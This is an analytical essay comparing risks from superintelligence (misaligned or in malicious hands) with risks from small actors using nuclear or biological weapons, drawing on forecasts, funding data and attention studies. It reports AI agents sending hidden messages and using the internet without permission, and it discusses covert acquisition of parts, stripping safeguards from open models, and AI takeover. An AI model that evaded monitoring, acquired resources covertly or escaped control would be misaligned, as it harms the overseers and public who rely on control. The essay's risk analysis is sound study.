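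People also have to notice that something is wrong. At OpenAI, a team saw some of the agents' messages and forbidden internet use in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the July crash didn't realise what the messages meant. The alert that exposed the full extent of this activity came on July 19, 68 days after the first message. Those agents made little effort to hide. A superintelligence that tried harder to hide could order parts from ordinary companies, a few at a time, through people who didn't know what the parts were for.

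A malicious head of government might not need to hide anything, because the factories would already be running and officials could describe the work as national defence. The window would then protect people only if somebody with enough power, at home or abroad, was willing to intervene.

### Which outcomes humanity could recover from

Weapons and superintelligence also differ in the worst outcomes they could cause. The table compares five outcomes by how far each would reach and whether humanity could recover.

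| Outcome | Reach | Recovery | Most plausible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear explosion in one city | One region, unless it starts a war | Yes | A state, or a small actor that obtains fissile material |
| A pandemic with many survivors | The whole world | Probably, though it might take generations | A natural outbreak, an accident, a state or a small actor |
| Permanent rule by one group | A country or the whole world | No, if the rule is truly permanent | A malicious developer with a superintelligence |
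| Deliberate mass suffering | Everyone in the perpetrator's power | Only if someone can stop it | A malicious developer or a state |
| Extinction | Everyone | No | A misaligned or malicious superintelligence, or possibly a future weapon |

Hiroshima is now a city of more than a million people, so a city can recover from a nuclear attack. The greater danger to the rest of the world is escalation. Nielsen thinks an attack by a rogue group could plausibly set off a major nuclear war, and notes that experts disagree about whether such a war could destroy humanity.

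Pandemics have done lasting damage without ending human history. Europe's population took well over a century to recover from the Black Death. The Aztec state never recovered from smallpox, partly because the Spanish conquered what was left. A society that survives a disease may still lose control of its future to someone who exploits its weakness. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare a country that alone possessed superintelligence to the conquistadors, and everyone else to the Aztecs.

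Tyrannies have so far ended because the tyrant died, the people or the army rebelled, or a foreign power won a war. A superintelligence could make each of these less likely to end a tyranny. It could keep enforcing a dead ruler's wishes, do the work of soldiers who might rebel (which would also make AI-enabled coups possible), and leave no foreign power strong enough to intervene. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI surveillance could produce an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Nobody can know that such a regime would last forever, and one that fell after 300 years would not count as an existential catastrophe. But a small group with a bomb or a disease would be very unlikely to establish such a regime.

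Extinction is equally bad whether the AI that causes it was built to kill people or to make paper clips. Malice makes much more difference to suffering. An AI that is after the Earth's raw materials has no reason to keep people alive and in pain, but a sadist does, and so might a zealot who wants to punish unbelievers or a ruler who tortures hostages to make others obey.

Misalignment could also cause mass suffering, for example if an AI found people useful as experimental subjects, or if a fault reversed its goal of making them happy. But this requires a goal that involves living people, and many goals an AI might acquire by mistake would not involve them.

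On the other hand, a malicious person could leave a better world than a misaligned AI would. Most tyrants want at least their families and followers to live well. Even if such tyrants ruled forever, many people might still be happy, whereas an AI that maximized paper clips would leave no one alive. Malice can therefore lead to outcomes better or worse than extinction. Whether malice is worse on average depends on how many of the people able to seize a superintelligence are sadists or zealots, and how many merely want power.

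### Dangerous knowledge from a well-behaved AI

A superintelligence could also make small actors more dangerous without ever misbehaving or falling into the wrong hands. Nielsen and Sotos agree that the danger lies in the power to do harm, whoever has it. Sotos thinks superintelligence matters little because the deadly tools already exist, but Nielsen thinks it matters a great deal because it could discover many more of them and make them easy to use.

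Nielsen argues that people want AI to understand the world as deeply as possible because that understanding leads to new medicines and materials, but it also reveals new ways to do harm. Quantum mechanics made modern electronics possible and helped lead to nuclear weapons, and he thinks nobody could have had the benefits without the dangers. An AI that did exactly what its makers wanted would still come across dangerous knowledge while doing useful work.

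Its makers could train it not to share that knowledge. Nielsen expects such barriers to fail eventually, because companies, armies and open-source programmers will disagree about which knowledge is too dangerous to share, and because people can remove the barriers. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who retrained an open model for a few hundred dollars and made it far more helpful to someone seeking a biological weapon.

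The worst discovery would be what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. Nobody knows of one. If one is possible, human scientists might take centuries to find it or never find it, but a superintelligence could find it quickly. Once the recipe spread, a small group could use it to cause extinction without having a superintelligence.

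Nuclear terrorism might become easier in a similar way. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, believed a very simple bomb was possible. Amateurs later produced designs, and Nielsen suggests that nobody has built a bomb from them because fissile material is so hard to get. An AI that discovered an easy way to produce the material would remove the main obstacle small groups face today.

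Scientists sometimes abandon research they consider too dangerous. In 2024 a group of them published a warning about "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of normal molecules, and those who had been working towards it stopped. Such restraint is easiest when only a few specialists can do the work and they all know each other. It would be much harder if anyone could ask an AI to continue the research.

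Nielsen concludes that much work on aligning AI is counterproductive because it makes AI easier to sell, which brings the dangerous knowledge sooner, and does little to stop people from using that knowledge. He considers the possibility of an AI escaping human control only one form of a wider problem.

This goes too far, because alignment also lowers the risk from the AI itself, as Kirk-Giannini replied to Yum. The most promising reply to Nielsen's argument is that a superintelligence could help with defence, but nobody could trust it to do so without alignment. An aligned superintelligence could look for dangerous technologies before anyone else found them, design vaccines, repair software and help the police find plots.

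Nielsen thinks a version of this reply is the best one sceptics have. He accepts that societies have usually dealt with the dangers of new technology as they appeared, and that this has worked for thousands of inventions. He doubts it would work if AI's abilities grew too fast for governments to keep up. Experts can badly misjudge such jumps. Admiral William Leahy, for example, speaking as an authority on explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen adds that some weapons may have no defence, however clever the defender.

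Computer security gives some reason for hope. Pilz and colleagues suggested that defenders with the best AI can repair flaws before weaker models spread. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders currently have such an advantage, though it may be brief.

In biology, though, defenders face the same delays that Sotos expects to slow an attacking superintelligence. An AI might design a vaccine in an hour, but people would still have to test it, then make and deliver billions of doses. A friendly superintelligence would help most if people used its advice before an attack to build factories, stockpile protective equipment and set up systems for detecting outbreaks. Sotos dismisses creating a superintelligence to protect humanity as "building God". That is a good warning against relying on one, but it doesn't show that one would fail.

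How much protection people would need depends on whether a recipe for ruin exists. Nielsen thinks it probably does, but an acquaintance he greatly respects thinks it extremely unlikely, and Nielsen admits that neither of them can prove the other wrong. Without such a recipe, ordinary precautions and help from AI might be enough to contain small actors. If there is one, a defence that stopped 99% of attempts would still fail eventually. Stopping every attempt might require a superintelligence that watched almost everyone, and whoever controlled it would have most of what they needed to rule permanently.

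## What the estimates say about likelihood, timing and priority

Nobody can calculate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, so anyone choosing between these threats has to rely partly on guesses. Published estimates of the chance that an engineered disease will destroy humanity or its future within roughly a century range from 0.01% to 3.3%.

### Estimates from 2008 to 2026

Some of the figures people still quote come from *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), for which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked participants at an Oxford conference to guess the chances of various disasters before 2100. They warned readers to treat the results with caution, partly because they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. But according to *Database of existential risk estimates*, an online collection, most of its readers had probably seen the figures and may have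 let them influence major decisions. Sotos took his 5% figure for superintelligence from the 2008 survey.

The philosopher Toby Ord published estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He meant them only to show the right order of magnitude, and he assumed that people would come to take the risks more seriously.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their answers. Hadshar summarises the results on AI, and Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* covers those on disease. The organisers kept the worst disease questions out of the team discussions because they feared participants would come up with dangerous ideas. They put those questions in a separate survey, and only seven biology specialists answered its final round.

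The main update since then is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public in May and June 2026. Respondents considered a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Estimate | Who answered | Outcome and deadline | AI | Engineered disease | Nuclear weapons |
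|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Conference participants | A billion deaths before 2100 | 5% | 10% | 10% war, 1% terrorism |
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Conference participants | Extinction before 2100 | 5% | 2% | 1% war, 0.03% terrorism |
| Ord, 2020 | Ord alone | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.8% | 4% |
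| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Specialists in each field | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 3% | – |
| Tournament, 2022 | Specialists in each field | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 3% | 1% | – |
| Panel, 2026 | AI experts | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% slow, 10% rapid | – | – |

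All the figures except Ord's are medians.

Which threat ranks higher depends on the size of the disaster. In 2008 the respondents thought an engineered pandemic was three times as likely as a superintelligence to kill a million people (30% against 10%) and twice as likely to kill a billion, but they thought a superintelligence was more likely to cause extinction. Their median estimate for superintelligence was 5% for both a billion deaths and extinction, so many of them probably thought that a superintelligence able to kill a billion people would kill everyone. Sotos calls concern about superintelligence "at most secondary, and possibly superfluous". The survey he cites supports this view for disasters that kill a million or a billion people, but not for extinction.

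The superforecasters' 2022 estimates followed the same pattern for nuclear weapons. They thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but much less likely to kill nearly everyone.

A risk estimate can look high because its threshold for catastrophe is low. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about the following five years. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI-related weapons and cyberattacks above 10%, even if governments and companies took sensible, affordable precautions. They gave a similar estimate for AI concentrating power in a few hands. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because an event could count as catastrophic if it cost $100 billion and killed nobody.

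### Whom to believe

In the tournament, the specialists thought extinction from an engineered disease was 100 times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction from AI about eight times as likely. The organisers recruited some of the specialists through groups that work on existential risk, and people who choose that career are probably more worried than most.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Their lower estimates may reflect good judgement, but may also reflect how well they knew each other's opinions.

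Their record on AI itself is poor. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

Superforecasters came much closer than virologists when predicting what AI would enable people to do. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of Active Site's laboratory trial before they came out. The median superforecaster expected 16% of beginners with AI to complete the core tasks and the median virologist expected 40%, but only 5% did. So forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast AI improves and overestimate how much it helps beginners, and these errors push estimates of the danger in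 opposite directions.

By the superforecasters' own reasoning, the 2022 figures for AI probably need raising. Those who answered a follow-up survey put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but at 1% if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can replace human workers, arrived by 2070. AGI by 2070 now looks more likely than it did in 2022. But the AI experts on the 2026 panel were no more pessimistic than those in the tournament. They gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe in the scenario with rapid AI progress, while the tournament's AI experts gave 12% without assuming rapid progress.

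### Epidemics that people cause

The most useful estimates for the next few years are about epidemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a July 2025 study in which 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert estimated 0.3%, and 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of solving laboratory problems.

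Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. If the experts had correctly judged how much this would raise the risk, later forecasts should have been close to 1.5%. Yet the people Parry and colleagues surveyed afterwards also gave a median of 0.3%, which fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after learning the trial's results. The comparison is rough, because the surveys had different participants and the later one also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, but it is a reason to distrust forecasts of how much a test score will raise the risk. The participants also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their first answers running from 0.005% to 1%.

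Both surveys counted laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and states as well as small actors. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, is unusual in estimating the risk from individuals and very small groups alone. He estimates a 0.15% chance each year that they will cause an epidemic, and 2,000 expected deaths a year. If AI became good at coaching people through both the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody added safeguards, he thinks these figures would rise to about 1% and 14,000. Eleven reviewers gave somewhat lower median estimates of the annual chance of an epidemic, 0.1% rising to 0.6%.

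Righetti's 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13% a year, and its low end equals his central estimate for a world without the extra help. Experts still agree more about this risk than about nuclear terrorism, where Bunn's and Mueller's estimates differ by a factor of about 100 million.

### What the categories leave out

Almost none of these estimates isolates either threat. Respondents to the Oxford survey estimated how many people a superintelligence would kill, but were not asked whether anyone would have intended the deaths. Ord's 10% is for "unaligned" AI, so it excludes a dictator using an obedient AI. Tournament participants forecast whether AI would cause a catastrophe for any reason.

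The 2026 panel came a little closer by asking what might lead to a much smaller disaster that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Its members most often named cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They ranked deliberate human weaponization of AI lower, alongside transport accidents. But cyberattacks are usually deliberate, so this ranking doesn't separate malice from accident. It is also weak evidence about disasters that kill hundreds of millions.

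The estimates for weapons are slightly better because they distinguish between types of threat. The Oxford survey separated nuclear terrorism from nuclear war, and the tournament separated biological attacks by states from those by other actors. Superforecasters expected 0.038 biological attacks by non-state actors that killed over 100,000 people by 2050, and 0.15 by states, so non-state actors accounted for about a fifth of the expected attacks. The figure for non-state actors is equivalent to about 0.14% a year, close to Righetti's. The two estimates aren't entirely independent, because the Forecasting Research Institute also helped run his survey of reviewers.

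The biology specialists' answers are harder to reconcile. Their median estimates for attacks on this scale were zero for both states and non-state actors, yet they gave a 3% chance that an engineered disease would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Accidents or the years after 2050 may explain some of the difference. Williams suggests that the specialists may not have connected their answers, or may have been thinking of an AI that releases a disease itself, which might not count as a non-state actor.

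A rough calculation with the superforecasters' figures shows why the missing categories matter. If non-state actors account for a fifth of the 0.8% risk from engineered disease, they contribute 0.16%. Malicious developers would pose an equal risk if they accounted for about 8% of the 2.13% risk from AI. They would pose a smaller risk at 2% and a much larger one at 40%, but nobody has asked forecasters to estimate this share.

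We can't conclude from the published figures whether malicious developers are more dangerous than small actors with weapons, because a high estimate for AI may be almost entirely about accidents and a high estimate for disease may be mostly about governments. Adding the figures could also count some disasters twice, such as an attack by a terrorist who made a disease with AI's help. Some members of the 2026 panel thought AI was becoming so closely linked to other dangers that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it.

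### When a superintelligence might arrive

The people who build AI expect very capable systems much sooner than most outside forecasters do. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as a system that can outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the chance of it happening by 2039 was 25%, and by 2050 it was 50%, which makes the overall chances about 20% and 40%. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

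Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. He uses AGI to mean a system that matches human thinking across a broad range of abilities. His definition differs from the panel's, but both describe something short of superintelligence.

Todd found that AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, and that events they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. If Hassabis's forecast likewise took one to three times as long to come true, AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035. This extrapolates a long way from short-range predictions, but that range would still be far earlier than the panel's median.

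Even careful forecasters often change their estimates of when AGI will arrive. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who specialise in the question, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

The most alarming recent forecast comes from Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In November he put the odds of a superintelligence appearing within twelve months at about one in three if AI companies don't slow down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He put the risk over three years near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail*).

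The 2026 panel's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 1%, even with rapid progress. Some of the gap between this and Christiano's estimate comes from the definitions, since an AI takeover might not kill a tenth of humanity. But Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, so most of the disagreement is probably about the risk itself.

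His figures are also mainly about misaligned AI. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him defining a takeover as a situation where AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and nobody can stop them. A human dictator who gave the AI its orders wouldn't fit that description.

Christiano also worries about theft but gives no probability for it. He says "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal systems. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, which could take six to 12 months. If he is right about the timing, a company could have a superintelligence before it had the security to prevent its theft.

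### From probability to priority

Even a reliable probability wouldn't settle which threat should come first. The value of an effort to reduce a risk depends on how likely the disaster is, how much harm it would do, and what share of the risk the effort removes:

expected deaths prevented = probability × deaths × share of the risk removed

Suppose two efforts cost the same. One makes attacks with weapons of mass destruction harder, and the other makes superintelligence safer.

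| | Attack with a weapon | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2% | 0.1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 50 million | 8 billion |
| Expected deaths | 1 million | 8 million |
| Share of the risk the effort removes | 20% | 1% |
| Expected deaths prevented | 200,000 | 80,000 |

The risk from superintelligence is eight times as large as the risk from weapons, but the money does 2.5 times as much good when spent on reducing the risk from weapons. The two efforts would do equal good if the superintelligence effort removed 2.5% of its risk instead of 1%.

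Forecasters have said more about how to reduce the risk from disease than about how to reduce the risk from AI. In the 2025 epidemic study, experts estimated a yearly risk of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus. They thought this would fall to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to check customers and orders. Paul Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

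If safeguards could remove 68% of the risk from engineered disease, the superforecasters' figures imply that an equally expensive effort on AI would have to remove about 26% of AI risk to prevent as many catastrophes, and about 2% to reduce extinction risk by as much. With the specialists' figures, it would have to remove 17% to match on catastrophes and 23% to match on extinction. These comparisons are rough, because the 68% comes from a question about much smaller epidemics and there is no cost estimate for either effort. The figures also cover disease and AI risks from every source, so they don't show whether small actors or malicious developers pose the greater risk.

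**Future generations.** The table counts only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent future people from existing. Anyone who counts those lives as a loss would add them to the 8 billion, and in the example only 12 billion more would make the two efforts equal. At today's rate, about that many people will be born in the next 90 years. Someone who cares equally about all future centuries would therefore put superintelligence well ahead. The original ranking would stand for someone who sees no loss in people never being born.

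But a disaster that kills 50 million people could lead to something worse, such as a nuclear war. If one in 400 such disasters ended in extinction, the two efforts would reduce extinction risk by the same amount. If one in 100 did, the effort against weapons would reduce it by four times as much as the other effort. So caring about the distant future doesn't automatically make superintelligence the priority.

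Counting deaths also misses catastrophes that kill few people. A permanent dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe but add almost no deaths to the table. This omission is serious when the threat is a malicious developer who wants to rule.

**Timing.** Work that finishes too late does no good, so if the work on superintelligence took five years and there were an even chance of superintelligence arriving sooner, the expected benefit would fall from 80,000 lives to 40,000. Someone who shares Christiano's view should favour measures that work within months, such as better security at AI companies, while someone who believes the panel's dates has more reason to fund slow research and train new specialists.

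If superintelligence is expected soon, there is still reason to spend money on reducing the risk from weapons, because the AI systems that come before it may also help small actors. If it is expected later, it is easier to deal with weapons first, provided that the work on AI can wait. The risk from weapons also recurs. If the 2% in the table is a risk per decade and people maintain the safeguards for 50 years, they prevent about a million expected deaths. A superintelligence might be most dangerous in the first few years after it arrives, in which case the work on AI has to succeed during those years.

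**Existing spending.** The first million dollars spent on a neglected problem usually does more good than the thousandth. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of the money spent on either threat removes a tenth of the remaining risk, that the world already spends $1 billion on weapons and $100 million on superintelligence, and that someone has another $100 million to give. Spending it on superintelligence would double that budget and prevent 800,000 expected deaths, while spending it on weapons would prevent about 14,000. If the existing budgets were reversed, the two options would be nearly equal, preventing about 115,000 expected deaths for superintelligence and 100,000 for weapons.

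The tournament's participants seem to have reasoned in this way. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both the experts and the superforecasters gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons more likely to cause a catastrophe. The organisers also asked them how they would divide $50 billion in a world where nobody spent anything on these risks. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave the largest share of that to nuclear weapons. Hadshar suggests they thought AI deserved less money than nuclear risk overall, but was further from having enough.

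## Whether concern for one threat takes from the other

Sotos thinks concern is much like a fixed budget, so worrying about superintelligence leaves less worry for weapons of mass destruction. This complaint is common in debates about AI, though most people who make it are defending a different cause. *Big bang, low bar* recounts how the editors of *Nature* urged people in 2023 to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and discuss the risks AI already posed.

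Many of the people who warn about extinction from AI see no conflict between that concern and concern about other threats. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ...". Concern about AI could still draw the public's attention, donors' money, or the time of governments and companies away from other threats, and the evidence differs for each.

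### Public attention

The claim that attention to one threat reduces attention to others usually rests on the "finite pool of worry", an idea developed by the psychologist Elke Weber. It holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (Agar and Vilaça, 2025) applies this idea to AI. It argues that films such as *Terminator 2* have made superintelligence "charismatic", in the way that Siberian tigers get more public sympathy than endangered mole-rats, and that superintelligence takes worry away from climate change.

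Agar and Vilaça separate worry that rises because of new evidence from worry that rises because of something like a good film. The distinction is useful, because someone who became more worried about AI after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face was responding to evidence. But Agar and Vilaça assume the finite pool of worry without testing it. Their argument also suits climate change better than weapons, since film-makers have often depicted plagues and nuclear war.

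Early tests gave some support to the idea that concern for one threat takes from concern for another. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews studies in which concern about climate change seemed to fall during economic crises in Britain and the United States. The Covid-19 pandemic was a harder test because it was an enormous and sudden new worry. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 1,858 British residents who answered in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during a lockdown. Their concern about climate change had barely changed, and 55% thought it was a bigger threat to the world's future than Covid-19, while 33% thought the opposite.

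People did talk less about climate change, however. Among British tweets that carried a location, the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same split in surveys, news and Twitter data from the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to the pandemic and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry less about it. So there seems to be a limit on attention that may not apply to worry. The passage from Weber that Agar and Vilaça quote to support a finite pool of worry is about attention.

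The war in Ukraine didn't displace worry about climate change either. *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War* compares European surveys from just before the 2022 invasion with surveys from later that year. Worry rose in 19 of 27 countries and fell in none.

But attention may matter more than worry in politics. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe an experiment in which Europeans supported climate policies less when a message mentioned Covid-19 or Russian military aggression than when it was about climate alone. So people may remain just as worried about one threat but be less willing to support policies against it when reminded of another.

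*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on AI. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how serious they would be.

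Stories about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. In the first experiment, people who read the stories also thought AI slightly more capable of causing those harms. In the second, readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as would be expected if the stories distracted people from them. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and the larger third experiment didn't replicate it. The figures they report for the third experiment are hard to reconcile with a true drop of more than about 0.2 points.

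These experiments don't test whether stories about superintelligence make people less concerned about nuclear or biological weapons. They also measure the immediate effect of five headlines, which may differ from the effect of years of news coverage. And participants could rate every problem as serious, whereas a newspaper has to choose which problems to put on its front page. Hoes was suitably cautious when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

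In the survey mentioned in the previous section, 272 AI experts each had to pick the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that most worried them for the next five years. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 23.5% picked the centralisation of power, which came second. An even spread would have given each area 12.5%. The top two areas are the closest matches on the list to small actors with weapons and to malicious developers, and concern for one doesn't seem to have displaced concern for the other among these experts.

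Warnings about superintelligence may not hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They find that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, Sotos has less reason to worry about talk of superintelligence than about talk of unemployment.

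### Money and staff

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 main philanthropic funders of AI safety. By its figures, they gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals count some money twice, because some of the funders give to each other. The 2026 total also includes $1 billion that the largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is allocating to catastrophic risks in general.

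Biosecurity gets much less from the same donors. Coefficient Giving expects its biosecurity team to direct more than $100 million this year. Governments spend far more on public health and defence against disease, but they would spend most of that money even if they didn't fear terrorists.

Governments also pay for most nuclear security. The US National Nuclear Security Administration requested $2.39 billion for nonproliferation and counterterrorism in the 2027 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). That request, for a single account concerned almost entirely with nuclear and radiological threats, exceeds the total the 13 funders expect to spend on AI safety this year.

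Private money for reducing nuclear risk is scarce, and this is where one would most expect donors to have left for AI. The MacArthur Foundation, once a major donor, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. Its goal had been to end the production of weapons-usable material and eliminate the stockpiles by 2025, and it had given $104 million to 87 organisations since 2014. Its reason for leaving had to do with nuclear weapons, not AI. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* reports that MacArthur's board could no longer see a way to reach the 2025 goal.

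Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated that MacArthur's exit would leave a gap of about $5 million a year, after allowing for new donors such as Longview Philanthropy. Longview, which is also one of the larger funders of AI safety, helped found a group of donors that awarded $5.44 million to 12 nuclear projects in January 2026 (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards*, 2026). In this case, donors' interest in catastrophic risks brought money to nuclear security as well as to AI.

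Coefficient Giving is also expanding several areas of its work at once. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, an increase of over 50%. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it has made most of its catastrophic-risk grants of over $20 million in 2026. While its total giving is growing this fast, it can give more to AI without giving less to biosecurity.

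Even a growing budget has to be divided. Coefficient recently approved $160 million for one organisation, Resolution, which Manifund counts as AI funding. That is about 29 times what the nuclear consortium awarded in its first round, which drew nearly 500 applications. Coefficient could have funded many of the unsuccessful applications instead. Concern about AI therefore has an opportunity cost for other causes, even if no donor has ever cancelled a nuclear grant to fund AI work.

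The same is true of every other use of the money, and some are much larger. The National Nuclear Security Administration also wants to raise its spending on U.S. nuclear warheads by $7.06 billion in a single year, nearly three times its whole budget for nonproliferation and counterterrorism. Someone who thinks nuclear security is underfunded has more reason to object to spending on warheads than to spending on AI safety.

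These figures also weaken the case for calling superintelligence neglected. In the previous section's illustration, the world spent $100 million on superintelligence and $1 billion on the threat from weapons. Actual spending on AI safety is now much closer to actual spending on the weapons threat. But a lot of the money for AI safety has nothing to do with malicious developers. For example, the OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million, includes defence against biological threats and AI's effects on young people in its programme.

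There is less evidence about staff, and it is mixed. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, offers up to $200,000 to those who move into either AI safety or biosecurity. All ten projects it was advertising in November were in biosecurity. AI companies have also been hiring specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Some presumably left universities or public agencies that needed them, but AI companies now pay them to keep working on the risks from these weapons.

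### Whether weapons of mass destruction are the distraction

Some policy writers have also argued that worry about weapons of mass destruction takes attention from other threats. In Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst argues that AI companies neglect guns and ordinary bombs, citing whom they hire, what they discuss in their risk reports and which outside groups they fund.

Brobst wants companies to give conventional weapons about the same importance, and to block more requests for help with them, such as translating the manual for a captured machine gun. He also wants companies to work with the police and intelligence agencies to identify suspicious accounts, even when a user hasn't clearly broken the company's rules. This would clearly reduce users' privacy, and Brobst himself lists compulsory surveillance among the heavy-handed regulations that a major attack might provoke.

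*AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (Fishman, 2026) makes a similar argument. Brian Fishman, who used to lead Facebook's work against terrorist groups, expects small groups to carry out attacks with increasingly autonomous weapons within the next few years. Armies need such weapons to be accurate, but terrorists willing to hit civilians can use much simpler AI. He suspects that companies emphasise grander threats partly because the government is both their customer and their regulator. Fishman has a commercial interest, which he declares, as co-founder of a firm that sells safety services to AI companies.

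Nobody can block requests to an open-weight model running on an attacker's own computer, so Fishman proposes other remedies. He wants Congress to make clear that deliberately retraining a model to help with violence counts as premeditation, and that doing so for a designated terrorist group counts as material support. He also wants likely targets to prepare physical defences against drones.

Tech Against Terrorism found that models refused only a minority of requests about acquiring firearms, which is some evidence of the gap that both men describe. But it doesn't show that work on biological weapons caused the gap. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can afford to employ both firearms experts and virologists.

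The two concerns are more likely to conflict over how many refusals customers will accept. A filter that blocks questions about military equipment will also block historians, journalists and soldiers, and a company that annoys too many of them may loosen its rules in general. Hardly anyone needs detailed help with a dangerous pathogen, so strict rules there drive away fewer customers. This may explain better than fascination with doomsday why companies restricted help with the deadliest weapons first.

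Neither writer wants companies to stop worrying about weapons of mass destruction. Fishman says helping terrorists isn't the most profound risk from AI, and he counts novel biological weapons among the greater risks. Brobst is right that companies should consider how likely an attack is as well as how bad it would be. But a biological attack could kill so many people that it might still deserve more of their effort.

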